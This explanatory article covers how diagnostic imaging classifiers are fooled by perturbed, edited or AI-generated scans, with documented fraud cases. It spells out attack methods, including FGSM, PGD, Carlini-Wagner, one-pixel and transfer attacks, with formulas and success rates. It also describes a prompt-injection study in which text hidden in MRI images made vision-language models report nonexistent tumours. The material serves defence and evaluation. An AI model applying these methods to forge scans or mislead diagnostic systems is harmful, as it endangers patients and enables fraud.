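# Fabricated medical scans and diagnostic imaging AI: how classifiers are fooled and how well fakes can be detected

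## Diagnostic classifiers, fabricated scans and how failure is measured

A diagnostic classifier is a model that takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray, CT scan or mammogram, and outputs a score for each disease it was trained to recognise. Hospitals use these models to move urgent scans up the reading queue and to give radiologists a second opinion, and image-reading models have begun to be used in processing insurance claims. All of these uses rely on the image coming from a real examination of the patient named on it.

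A fabricated scan breaks that assumption. The term covers any scan that is not a faithful record of an examination, whether somebody has altered the pixel values, painted in a tumour or generated the whole image by computer. Some fabricated scans make a classifier misread an image that a doctor would read correctly. Others convincingly show a disease the patient doesn't have, so the classifier reads the image correctly but gives the wrong result for the patient. These failures need different remedies, and telling them apart requires some terms, starting with those for a classifier's output.

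### From image to score to answer

Nearly all current diagnostic classifiers are neural networks, which compute their scores through many steps of simple arithmetic using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers feed the network thousands of images whose diagnoses they already know, and after each batch they adjust the weights slightly to bring the scores closer to the known answers.

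An X-ray is stored as a grid of numbers, one per pixel. The network combines them, layer by layer, into a single number *z* for each disease, then converts *z* into a score between 0 and 1, typically with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A *z* of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a *z* of 3 gives about 0.95. People often treat this score as a probability, which is justified only if someone has checked that, for example, nine in ten patients who score 0.9 have the disease.

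A score isn't yet an answer. Somebody has to pick a threshold, and the software then reports disease whenever the score reaches it.

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) built a breast cancer classifier from 4,346 mammograms of 1,284 women at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, 366 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer. They set aside a tenth of the patients for testing. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged 44 of the 74 test images with cancer and cleared 319 of the 364 without.

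Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the classifier flags, here 44 of 74 (59.5%). Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it clears, here 319 of 364 (87.6%).

Accuracy alone is a poor measure here. The classifier was right on 363 of 438 images (82.9%), but a rule that always answers "no cancer" would have been right on 364 without detecting any cancers.

Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. A single pair of sensitivity and specificity values therefore describes performance at only one threshold. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives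 1.

Zhou and colleagues' classifier had an AUC of 0.82, meaning that it gave the cancer image the higher score in about 82% of the 26,936 possible pairs of one cancer image and one cancer-free image from the test set. That is a respectable ranking, but the classifier missed 30 of the 74 cancers at the threshold used. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, so a buyer who sees only an AUC knows rather little about how the product will perform in practice.

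All these figures hold for scans that resemble those in the test set. A different hospital, scanner or file format introduces distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was built on and those it is used on. This shift can lower performance even without an attack.

### The generators

Three families of software produce most of the fakes that researchers use in tests. Any model that produces or alters an image in this way is called a generator.

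Generative adversarial networks (GANs), introduced in 2014, consist of two neural networks trained against each other. The first, G, turns random numbers or an existing image into a new image. The second, D, receives real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. Training adjusts D to raise E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))], where *x* stands for real images and *z* for G's inputs, and adjusts G to lower it. D gets better at telling real images from generated ones, and G gets better at producing images that D misclassifies. If training ended ideally, D would output 0.5 for every image. In practice, GAN training is unstable, especially with large images. Zhou and colleagues worked at 1728 × 1408 pixels, which they considered high because most earlier GAN work had used images between 28 × 28 and 1024 × 1024. They trained one generator to insert cancerous tissue into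 a healthy mammogram and another to remove it from a diseased one.

Diffusion models instead generate images by removing noise. Developers gradually add random noise to real images until only noise is left, and train a network to predict the noise in a noisy image. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and subtracts a little of the predicted noise at each step, often dozens of times, until a synthetic image emerges. A text description can steer each step, so a user can request a particular finding. RoentGen, an open-source diffusion model from Stanford Medicine researchers, generates chest X-rays this way. It supplied the fake chest images for the experiment described in *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

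General text-guided image editors, such as those in ChatGPT and its competitors, were not built for medicine, but they can create a picture from a typed description or alter one the user uploads. According to heise online's *Radiologists & AI often fail to detect manipulated X-ray images*, this puts anatomically plausible X-rays within reach of laypeople for the first time. That seems to be the main change, since a GAN requires training data, hardware and someone who knows how to train it.

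*Text Over Image* (Chiu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gives some indication of how reliably AI models can alter medical images. To build its test collection, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image edited real images to change the diagnosis. Gemini-2.5-Pro then checked that the requested disease was visible, the anatomy plausible and the picture realistic, and sent failures back for up to five rounds. Clinicians reviewed the images that passed. For every image it kept, the procedure discarded an average of 1.2 failed attempts on NIH-CXR14, a public collection of chest X-rays, 0.4 on a private set of children's chest X-rays, and 0.1 on photographs of skin lesions. The editor therefore failed on roughly half its attempts on NIH-CXR14, the hardest of these collections, but this hardly mattered because another attempt costs very little.

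### Three kinds of fabricated scan, two questions

A perturbed scan is a real scan altered slightly so that a model's output changes but the diagnosis a clinician would give does not. An edited scan is a real scan with a finding added or removed, such as a lung nodule, a fracture or a breast mass. A wholly generated scan is an image produced by a generative model that does not record an examination of any patient.

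The difference that matters most shows up when one asks what the classifier got wrong. Two questions apply to any scan.

- The content question: what disease, if any, does this image show?
- The origin question: does this image record a real examination of the patient it is attributed to?

Developers train diagnostic classifiers only to identify what a scan shows. When a scan has been perturbed, the classifier gets this wrong, for example by reporting pneumonia when the image still shows a lung that any radiologist would call healthy. This is a defect in the classifier, and in principle a better one wouldn't have it.

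If someone forges a tumour into a healthy woman's mammogram and the classifier reports a tumour, its output is the correct answer to the content question, because the image does contain one. Learning that the patient has no tumour would require answering the origin question, which the classifier wasn't trained to do. Improving the classifier doesn't help, because a more sensitive model would detect the forged tumour more reliably.

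Zhou and colleagues gave every altered mammogram the label that its generator was aiming for, so a healthy breast with inserted cancer counted as "cancer". Against those labels the classifier's AUC was 0.94, higher than its 0.82 on the genuine images. As an answer to the content question, this is the best performance in the paper. Against the women's true condition, the same scores give an AUC of 1 − 0.94 = 0.06, which means that the classifier ranked the patients almost exactly backwards. Both numbers are correct, so readers need to find out which labels an evaluation of this type used before deciding whether a high AUC is a good result.

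In the same paper, Zhou and colleagues reasoned that a radiologist could catch invisible noise when the software's verdict doesn't match a normal-looking picture. A radiologist could also catch a completely substituted image by comparing it with the patient's old scans, earlier diagnoses and medical history. A targeted change to the diagnostically important part of a real scan is harder to catch, because the picture supports the verdict and the rest of the anatomy still belongs to the patient.

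This is plausible, but it assumes that a radiologist is reading the scan, has the chart open and has time to question what she sees. Where the software's answer goes straight into an automated queue, no human checks any of the three, and the ranking no longer holds.

### Where a fabricated scan can enter

The most alarming entry point is the hospital's own image archive, because doctors act on what is in it. In 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a briefing on the risk, *Medical Device Image*, after researchers developed an attack that altered CT and MRI images and tried it in a penetration test (an authorized break-in) at a participating hospital. The department concluded that medical imaging systems lacked sufficient encryption. Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, who led the experiment that RSNA announced, worries that intruders on a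 hospital network could inject synthetic images to change diagnoses or undermine confidence in the digital record. Many staff have legitimate access and could do the same.

Insurance claims are an easier target because the claimant supplies the evidence and the insurer usually has no earlier scans to compare it with. Chiu and colleagues, two of whom work at Optum AI, part of the insurance and health services company UnitedHealth Group, pointed out that trusting a forged image leads to improper payouts, while wrongly flagging a genuine one can set off a long, costly investigation and delay someone's treatment.

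Courts face much the same problem with higher stakes per image. Tordjman's example is a personal injury suit resting on a fabricated fracture.

The two remaining routes are research datasets and journals, which probably deserve more attention than they get. Any classifier trained on a public dataset containing fabricated scans would learn false patterns, and any classifier evaluated on it would have unreliable test results. A journal figure is typically a small, cropped, compressed copy of a scan, with the patient's identity removed for good ethical reasons. These changes also remove nearly everything a suspicious reviewer could check.

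These routes differ in how much information accompanies the image. Zhou and colleagues' reassurance about the patient's chart applies to the hospital archive and partly to a court that can order disclosure, but not to a reviewer who has only a cropped figure.

### What the attacker knows

For perturbed scans, a lot depends on how much the attacker knows about the classifier. Researchers usually distinguish three levels.

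In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights. Because a neural network's output is calculated with arithmetic, the attacker can work out whether making each pixel slightly brighter would raise or lower the disease score, and then adjust all the pixels at once.

An attacker who has only the training data, or similar data, can train a stand-in classifier and find image changes that fool it. Those changes often fool the target classifier too, since models trained on the same images tend to make similar mistakes. Attackers can easily get the data when developers train on public collections, as many do in chest radiography.

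The third attacker can only submit images and see the classifier's output (a black-box attack). If the system returns a score with several decimal places, he can move an image's score towards the threshold by trial and error. If it returns only "disease" or "no disease", he needs far more attempts, and a hospital can make the attack considerably harder by limiting or logging queries.

Testing a classifier against an attacker who has full knowledge of the model shows how it performs in close to the worst case. The result doesn't predict how often real fraud would succeed, because few fraudsters will have a vendor's model weights. A classifier that withstands this test will probably also withstand weaker attackers, but good results against weaker attackers don't show that it would withstand one with full knowledge.

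All of this matters much less for edited and wholly generated scans, because someone who wants a classifier to report a fracture can put a convincing fracture in the image. Chiu and colleagues' editing procedure did not use the diagnostic software that might later read the results. It only had to produce an image that looked like the disease, since every competent classifier responds to that appearance.

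### Documented cases

Frauds involving medical images are fairly easy to find, but the public record has very few involving AI-generated scans, and possibly none in which a court or official body has established that a generative model made the scan.

The best-documented cases involved real images of the wrong person. In 2025 the US Department of Justice announced a ten-year prison sentence for Jorge Zamora-Quezada, a Texas rheumatologist whose scheme involved more than $118 million in false claims, of which insurers paid over $28 million. According to the department's announcement, *Texas Doctor Who Falsely Diagnosed Patients Sentenced to 10 Years’ Imprisonment*, he obstructed insurers' audits by fabricating missing patient files, in part by having ultrasounds taken of his employees and putting those images in the patients' records.

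A private hospital in Wuxi, China, did something similar on a large scale. The radiologist Zhu Chenggang noticed imaging-based diagnoses for people who had never been to his department. Global Times' *15 people under criminal coercive measures for falsifying medical records* (2024) reports that the records had no image number and that the system showed patients having a second MRI within a minute of the first, although a lumbar spine scan on that machine takes at least 10 to 15 minutes. The Nanjinger's *Wuxi Hospital Shut Down and 15 Investigated as Criminals in Insurance Fraud* adds that several patients had almost identical CT images.

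China's National Healthcare Security Administration later said that a physician would invent a hospital stay to suit the patient, and an ultrasound technician would copy matching images from the hospital's database of real examinations (Wang, 2024, *Wuxi hospital accused of rampant fraud*). Each invented stay brought in 5,000 to 8,000 yuan. The regulator put the total at nearly 22.3 million yuan ($3.16 million), about half of it from fabricated records, and police detained 24 suspects.

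In a third case, Ukraine's State Bureau of Investigation accused a group of doctors in Odesa of selling disability status to men who wanted to avoid military service. The doctors allegedly charged $6,000 to $12,000 each and supplied complete medical files that included MRI scans. Investigators had identified 42 customers. Ukrinform's *Corruption scheme uncovered at regional MSEC in Odesa* does not explain how the doctors got the scans, though the easy way would have been to use those of real patients.

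Generative AI has been used in medical fraud, but so far mostly to forge paperwork. The Busan District Court in South Korea sentenced a man in his twenties to two years in prison for collecting insurance money with medical certificates he had forged using ChatGPT, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Created Medical Certificates with ChatGPT and Demanded Insurance Payouts*. The reported sum was 150 million won. A man in Shanghai used AI-made medical documents and images to claim food poisoning from several restaurants, and obtained 2,500 yuan from two of them before police arrested him. The source for this case, OECD's *Man Uses AI to Forge Medical Documents for Restaurant Extortion in Shanghai* (2026), is an automatically written entry in an incident database, and it is unclear from the entry whether the images were scans.

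Insurers' accounts are consistent with this. The British insurer Aviva detected more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025. The AI fakery described in eWeek's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims as Aviva Fraud Hits £233M* (2026) consists of staged car accidents, altered documents and exaggerated damage. In Pennsylvania, the health system UPMC and the state agency that runs Medicaid both told a reporter that they had seen no significant number of AI-generated fraud attempts, according to RecentlyHeard's *AI-powered Healthcare Fraud Has Insurers On Their Toes*. The insurer Highmark is nevertheless adding a tool that looks for pixel-level anomalies in medical images.

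The absence of cases is only weak evidence that there is no fraud, because these counts would miss any fake scan that went undetected. Even radiologists who knew that fakes were present distinguished real from AI-generated X-rays with only 75% accuracy on average in the experiment that RSNA announced.

The Texas and Wuxi cases also show a limit of detection. Every image was a faithful record of an examination, but of somebody else, so none was a fabricated scan in the sense used above. A detector (a model that classifies scans as genuine or fabricated) that searches pixels for traces of a generator would have correctly passed them all. Yet the answer to the origin question was "no" every time. The Wuxi hospital was caught because a person found it odd that image numbers were missing, timings were impossible, and the same picture appeared in several files.

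### Counting successful attacks

Researchers usually measure an attack's effect on a classifier by its attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the classifier gets wrong after they are altered. Zhou and colleagues' classifier was right on 363 of its 438 test images, but gave the wrong diagnosis for the patient on the altered versions of 251 of those 363, an attack success rate of 69.1%. Dividing by all 438 images, including those the classifier got wrong before the attack, would lower the figure to 57.3%.

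In an invented example, a classifier reads 200 scans and gets 150 right and 50 wrong. After someone perturbs all 200, it misreads 60 of the 150 it had read correctly and happens to get 5 of the other 50 right.

| What the evaluator counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 60 / 150 | 40% |
| New errors over all scans | 60 / 200 | 30% |
| All errors after the attack | 105 / 200 | 52.5% |

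A vendor would presumably prefer the 30% figure, and someone selling a defence the 52.5%. The 52.5% includes 45 errors that the classifier was making before the attack. An attack that changed nothing would score 25% by that method, since 50 of the 200 scans were wrong to begin with. The figure is still useful to a hospital, which cares how often the answer is wrong whatever the cause, but it mixes the classifier's ordinary weakness with its vulnerability to attack.

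A pooled rate can mislead even when its denominator is right. Zhou and colleagues' 69.1% combines two results: removing cancer changed the classifier's answer on 42 of 44 images (95.5%), while inserting it changed the answer on 209 of 319 (65.5%). Most of the images were healthy, so the pooled rate is close to the lower one. If the images had been split evenly between diseased and healthy, the same two rates would have averaged about 80%. A missed cancer and a false alarm have different consequences for a hospital, so the separate rates are more useful than the pooled one.

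The attack success rate also depends on the classification threshold, even when the model and the attack stay the same. At a threshold of 0.5, a scan that scores 0.51 needs a much smaller alteration to the image to change its classification than one that scores 0.95.

The measure cannot be applied to wholly generated scans, because there is no original that the classifier could have read correctly first. An evaluator can still count how often the classifier reports the disease that the forger asked for, but a high count means that the generator draws the disease well and the classifier correctly identifies the scan's content.

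## Testing a classifier with small pixel changes

Scans with small pixel changes are the clearest test of whether a classifier correctly identifies what a scan shows. The changes don't alter the disease in the picture, so the original labels still apply and every flipped answer is an error.

### Why an invisible change can reverse an answer

Most image classifiers work with 256 levels of brightness, which software rescales to a range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Each step between levels is then 1/255, or about 0.004. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) describe changes of up to 2/255 as near-imperceptible in 224 × 224 pixel images, and changes of up to 32/255 as clearly visible.

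Two levels out of 255 can matter because a classifier adds up evidence from every pixel. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x₁ to xₙ are the pixel values, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and b is a constant. The classifier converts the total z, called the logit, into its score.

Suppose the image has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, every weight is either +0.005 or −0.005, and a diseased scan has a logit of 1.5. Its score is 0.82, so at a threshold of 0.5 the software reports disease. An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 2/255 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the logit by only 0.005 × 2/255, or about 0.00004, but all 50,176 changes together lower it by about 1.97. The logit falls to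 −0.47 and the score to 0.39, so the software reports no disease.

If each pixel instead goes up or down by 2/255 at random, most of the changes cancel out. The typical total grows with the square root of the number of pixels, and that square root is 224 here, so the logit moves by only about 0.009 and the score stays at 0.82. For random changes to move the logit by 1.5, each pixel would have to move by about 1.34, which is more than the full range from black to white. A classifier can therefore be almost immune to ordinary noise and still fail badly when small changes are chosen to fool it.

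The aligned change has 224 times the effect of the random one here. This factor depends only on the number of pixels, so it would be the same if all the weights were larger or smaller. For mammograms of 1728 × 1408 pixels, the size that Zhou and colleagues used, it would be about 1,560.

Neural networks are nearly linear over small changes to their input, though not over large ones. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual explanation, that these networks consist largely of linear pieces. For a small enough change, the whole network behaves much like the classifier above, with a different set of weights for each scan. Overfitting and unfinished training don't cause the problem, so more ordinary training doesn't fix it.

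### Three ways to compute the change

The formulas for the standard attacks share a few symbols. The original scan is x, its correct label is y, and f(x; θ) is the output of a network with weights θ. The loss L is a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct label, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per pixel, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that pixel got brighter.

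The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, takes a single step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x; θ), y))

The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to +1 or −1, and ε (epsilon) is the most that any pixel may change. Every pixel moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. For the linear classifier, this is the attack described above, and no other change within the same limit raises the loss more. In a real network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so a direction that raises the loss at the start of the step may no longer do so by the end.

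Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues proposed in 2017 as a general test of robustness, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = clip( x⁽ⁱ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(x⁽ⁱ⁾; θ), y)) )

Here x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the image after i steps and α is the step size. The clip function keeps every pixel within ε of its original value.

FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change and look for the most damage. The Carlini-Wagner attack, also from 2017, looks for the smallest change that does the damage:

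minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max( Z_y(x′) − max Z_j(x′), −κ )

The change is δ, and ‖δ‖₂² is the sum of its squared pixel values, so the first term keeps the change small. Z_j is the network's logit for answer j, Z_y is the logit for the correct answer, and the inner maximum is taken over the wrong answers. The function g is positive while the correct answer has the highest logit. It stops falling once a wrong answer's logit exceeds the correct answer's by κ (kappa), a margin the attacker chooses, and from then on the search only shrinks the change. The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms, and the pixels of x + δ must stay between 0 and 1.

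The smallest change that lowers the linear classifier's logit from 1.5 to 0 is about 0.006 per pixel, or one and a half grey levels. If the weights differed in size, the Carlini-Wagner attack would change the heavily weighted pixels most and the others very little, whereas FGSM would change every pixel by the same amount.

### The first medical tests

Finlayson and colleagues built three classifiers modelled on the best-known successes of medical AI at the time. One was trained to detect diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes) in photographs of the eye, one pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) in X-rays from NIH-CXR14, and one melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. All three started from ResNet-50, a standard network that was pretrained, meaning it had already learned to sort everyday photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection.

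The researchers ran 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) with ε = 0.02 on the classifier itself. They then ran the same attack on a separately trained copy and tested the resulting images on the original. They also tried a patch, a visible pattern stuck onto the image. As a control, they pasted in a piece of a real image that the classifier had scored strongly for the wrong answer.

| Images given to the classifier | Eye: accuracy | Chest: accuracy | Skin: accuracy |
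|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, computed on the classifier itself | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, computed on a separate copy | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch, computed on a separate copy | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch cut from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

With access to the classifiers' weights, the attack produced a wrong answer on every image, at an average confidence of 100%. Attacks developed on copies of the classifiers were less successful, with a success rate of about 84% for chest images and 57% for skin images, assuming that the images the classifiers had misread before the attack stayed wrong.

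Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) published *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* in *Science*. Their main example is a photograph of a harmless mole that a network classified as benign with over 99% confidence before the attack and as malignant with 100% confidence after it. They added that rotating a picture to a carefully chosen angle can have the same effect, which is hard to police because a dermatologist may hold the camera at any angle.

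The 2018 copies had the same design, pretraining and training collection as their targets. An outsider would rarely have such a close match. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020; journal version 2021) worked out which of these similarities mattered. They trained two network designs on eye photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes, computed attacks on one model and measured the AUC of another on the attacked images. They limited the change to 1% of the brightness range, about two and a half grey levels. It was nearly invisible in the eye and lymph node images, but they could faintly see it in X-rays when they compared the two versions side by side.

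As a control, they randomly shuffled the values of each computed change among the pixels and tested again. The shuffled changes lowered the eye classifiers' AUC from 0.86 to 0.85 and had no measurable effect on the classifiers for the other two tasks, while the unshuffled changes lowered AUC to 0.57 or below on all three. Without this control, readers of a vendor's test report can't tell whether an attack or ordinary image damage lowered performance.

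The effect of pretraining was dramatic, and not always in the same direction. These are the AUCs when target and stand-in had the same design and the same training images:

| Target and stand-in | Eye | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pretrained, before attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Both pretrained, after attack | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both trained from scratch, before attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
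| Both trained from scratch, after attack | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

The attack almost completely reversed the eye classifier's ranking, even though the attacker used a stand-in model and had no access to the classifier. The attack was somewhat weaker when the stand-in had a different design, but a pretrained eye classifier's score still fell to 0.24. Pretraining made the lymph node classifier less vulnerable.

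Bortsova and colleagues noticed that pretraining did more harm on tasks where it also improved the classifier more. It improved the eye classifier most and the lymph node classifier not at all. Their best guess is that two networks make similar mistakes when both retain much of what they learned from ImageNet. The results fit this explanation, but they cover only three tasks.

The attack also weakened when the stand-in learned from a different half of the same collection. The attacked lymph node classifier then kept an AUC of 0.67 instead of 0.41, and the eye classifier 0.56 instead of 0.44. This favours developers who have private data. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) found that medical classifiers are easier to fool than classifiers of everyday photographs, but its test gave the attacker the classifier's weights. Bortsova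 and colleagues found that without the weights, the change became visible before the attack reached full strength.

The paper recommends that developers consider avoiding pretraining, using unusual network designs, and keeping some details of how a product works secret, as long as the evaluation methods stay public. But avoiding pretraining can greatly reduce performance. With only 3,906 eye photographs to learn from, a pretrained classifier reached an AUC of 0.88, which fell to 0.13 under attack. One trained from scratch went from 0.61 to 0.60. The attack had little effect because that classifier was already too inaccurate for clinical use.

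The paper also recommends that the tester state exactly what the attacker knows, tune the size of the change to the type of scan, and try more than one attack. If PGD does worse than one-step FGSM on a model whose weights the tester has, the test is probably flawed.

### Changing a single pixel

Tsai, Lin and Lee (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, changed a single pixel by any amount. There are about 842 billion such changes to a 224 × 224 colour image, too many to try. The researchers started from 100 random candidates, combined them into new ones, kept whichever fooled the classifier better, and repeated this for up to 100 rounds. The method needs the classifier's scores but not its weights. It may need around 10,000 submissions for one scan, which ought to be visible in a hospital's logs.

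On a collection of chest X-rays labelled normal or pneumonia, changing one pixel made the classifier label 64% of the normal scans as pneumonia but none of the pneumonia scans as normal. With three pixels, the figures were 70% and zero. I think the classifier's existing errors explain the difference between normal and pneumonia scans better than any special property of pneumonia does. It labelled 35% of normal X-rays as pneumonia before any pixels were changed, so many of the rest were presumably close to the threshold.

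The highest success rates in the paper come from NIH-CXR14, where changing one pixel succeeded on 85% to 95% of scans. Any change in the list of findings counted as a success, such as adding "nodule" to an X-ray already marked "infiltration". A chest physician interviewed by Tsai and colleagues thought that only a change from disease to normal was dangerous, because a false finding usually leads to more tests that correct it. With one pixel changed, 28% to 54% of diseased scans in NIH-CXR14 were classified as normal, compared with at most 4% in the pneumonia, COVID-19 and retinal collections. The NIH-CXR14 classifier was also trained without any normal X-rays, so its "normal" answers deserve little weight.

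### Attacks on newer models

Recent work has concentrated on attackers who don't have the classifier's weights. In *LatAtk*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) train one network to outline the lesion and another to compute a change inside the outline. The second network targets the features a stand-in classifier relies on most, on the theory that other classifiers rely on them too. It also tries to preserve the fine texture of the image.

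They tested the attack on skin and retinal photographs with four standard network designs, all pretrained on ImageNet. Averaged over their pairings of stand-in and target networks, it fooled the classifier on about 55% of skin images with seven categories and 90% of retinal images with five. When skin lesions were classified only as benign or malignant, the average was 37%.

The method outperforms older attacks on the seven skin categories, but not consistently elsewhere. On retinal images, plain PGD beat it by 93.4% to 90.0% when the attack was transferred from VGG16 to ResNet50. Li and colleagues give the limit on each pixel's change as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these limits are about 2.5 and 25 grey levels. They used a numerical measure of image similarity to judge how well the changes were hidden. Since all the changes fall on the lesion itself,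 a dermatologist's opinion on whether it still looked like the same disease would have been more useful.

Foundation models are large networks, pretrained on huge datasets, that developers reuse for many tasks, so a weakness in one can affect many products. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, computed a single faint pattern that an attacker can add to any tissue image. Computing the pattern took 900 images and about 13 minutes on one graphics card. On nine tissue types, it cut the accuracy of the model it was computed on from 97.4% to 12.3%, about the same as guessing. It also cut the accuracy of two models not used in the computation, from 96.4% to 48.7% and from 97.2% to 25.5%.

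Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, as in the linear example. The pattern changed pixels by up to 20 levels out of 255, ten times as much as in that example, but Wang and colleagues describe the altered images as almost indistinguishable from the originals. Stained tissue is busy and colourful, so it probably hides such changes better than an X-ray does.

Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, have the same weakness. In *SafeMed-R1* (2025), models given extra training on medical images did well on ordinary scans but dropped to roughly 25% accuracy under PGD. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, attacked such models without access to their weights, changing only the background outside the region that matters for the diagnosis. An AI judge scored from 0 to 1 how far each answer had moved to a plausible but wrong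 diagnosis, so the scores aren't success rates. With pixel changes of up to 16/255, the attack scored 0.79 and 0.75 on two openly available general models and about 0.46 on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a limit of 4/255, the score for Gemini fell to 0.33.

An attack can work by changing only the lesion, as LatAtk does, or only the rest of the scan, as this attack does. A reviewer who inspects only the suspicious part of a scan would miss this attack.

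Some of these models are also fragile when no one is attacking them. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tested medical and general models on 40 kinds of image distortion, none designed to fool a particular model. When the models answered questions about the images, the medical ones lost under 20% of their performance, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 54%. Buyers should run this kind of test first, because poor image quality is far more common than sabotage.

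### Text hidden in a scan

Vision-language models can also read words in a picture, so an attacker can use text in the image to mislead them without needing gradients. In *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models could identify tumours in 600 brain MRI studies. None of the models had been validated for clinical diagnosis, and their median accuracy was only 69%, with a median specificity of 59%.

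When the researchers then placed the text of a false radiology report in the images, every model reported a tumour in every tumour-free study. In a second version, with text that human reviewers couldn't see, median accuracy fell to 43%, worse than tossing a coin, and the median model reported a tumour in 84% of the studies without one.

Warning the models in their instructions helped a little, bringing median accuracy back up to 56% and false tumour reports down to 67%, but three models still reported a tumour in every healthy brain.

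In the pixel attacks above, the classifier adds up thousands of tiny misleading signals. Here the model uses words in the image as evidence and gives them more weight than the anatomy. A conventional classifier that outputs only disease scores doesn't follow written statements in this way, so this attack is a reason to be careful about replacing one with a general-purpose model. Akbasli and colleagues conclude that instructions alone aren't enough protection, and call for systems that treat text in an image as untrusted, check where images came from, and require a person to verify the result.

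### What adversarial training and input cleaning recover, and what they cost

Adversarial training is the most direct defence. The developer attacks the classifier during training and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked images:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with no pixel of δ larger than ε

The inner maximum is the attack, usually PGD, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Each training step includes an attack, so training takes several times as much computing.

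The linear classifier illustrates why this tends to reduce accuracy. To resist the attack, it has to stop using pixels that each carry a little evidence. Halving all the weights doesn't help, because it halves both the attack's effect (from 1.97 to 0.98) and the logit (from 1.5 to 0.75), so the answer still flips. If a quarter of the pixels supply 1.0 of the original 1.5, and training removes the weights from all the others, the attack can lower the logit by only 0.49, to 0.51, and the diagnosis doesn't change. But the classifier no longer uses real evidence worth 0.5, and without it some borderline patients will be misdiagnosed.

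Making a model more robust can reduce its accuracy on clean images, though the size of the loss varies. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) describes this loss as the usual result, and Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues called it material in 2019. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) describes a model that became much more robust and kept its performance. That model judges image quality and finds faint test objects in CT images, a narrower task than diagnosing patients.

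Adversarial training also doesn't protect against everything. *SafeMed-R1* reports that its adversarially trained models stay accurate under PGD, the type of attack they were trained to resist. But *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) cites earlier comparisons in which chest X-ray classifiers remained partly vulnerable after adversarial training.

Input cleaning tries to remove the change from the image by blurring, resizing or denoising it, without altering the classifier. Tsai and colleagues list all three as possible countermeasures but did not test them. Blurring works well when the change varies sharply from one pixel to the next, because the changes to neighbouring pixels then cancel out, but it does little against a change that varies smoothly across the image. It can also obscure findings that are only a few pixels wide, such as the tiny calcium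 deposits that can be an early sign of breast cancer. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* points out that cleaning guarantees nothing when it fails to remove the change, and Bortsova and colleagues warn that attackers who know about a defence can often defeat it.

Whether a defence is worth the lost accuracy depends on how many perturbed scans arrive. Suppose a clinic reads 10,000 scans a year and a defence lowers accuracy by two percentage points. The clinic would misread 200 more patients' scans a year, so the defence would have to stop at least 200 successful attacks a year to make up for them. A hospital with no known attacks would struggle to justify this, but an insurer that pays claims automatically might decide differently.

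### Why not just change the report?

Anyone who can alter the pixels in a hospital's archive can probably alter the radiologist's report too, and a false sentence is much easier to produce than a perturbation. This objection seems mostly right for an intruder inside the hospital's systems. Tsai and colleagues' chest physician made the related point that doctors look at several images and the patient's history, so one altered picture may change very little.

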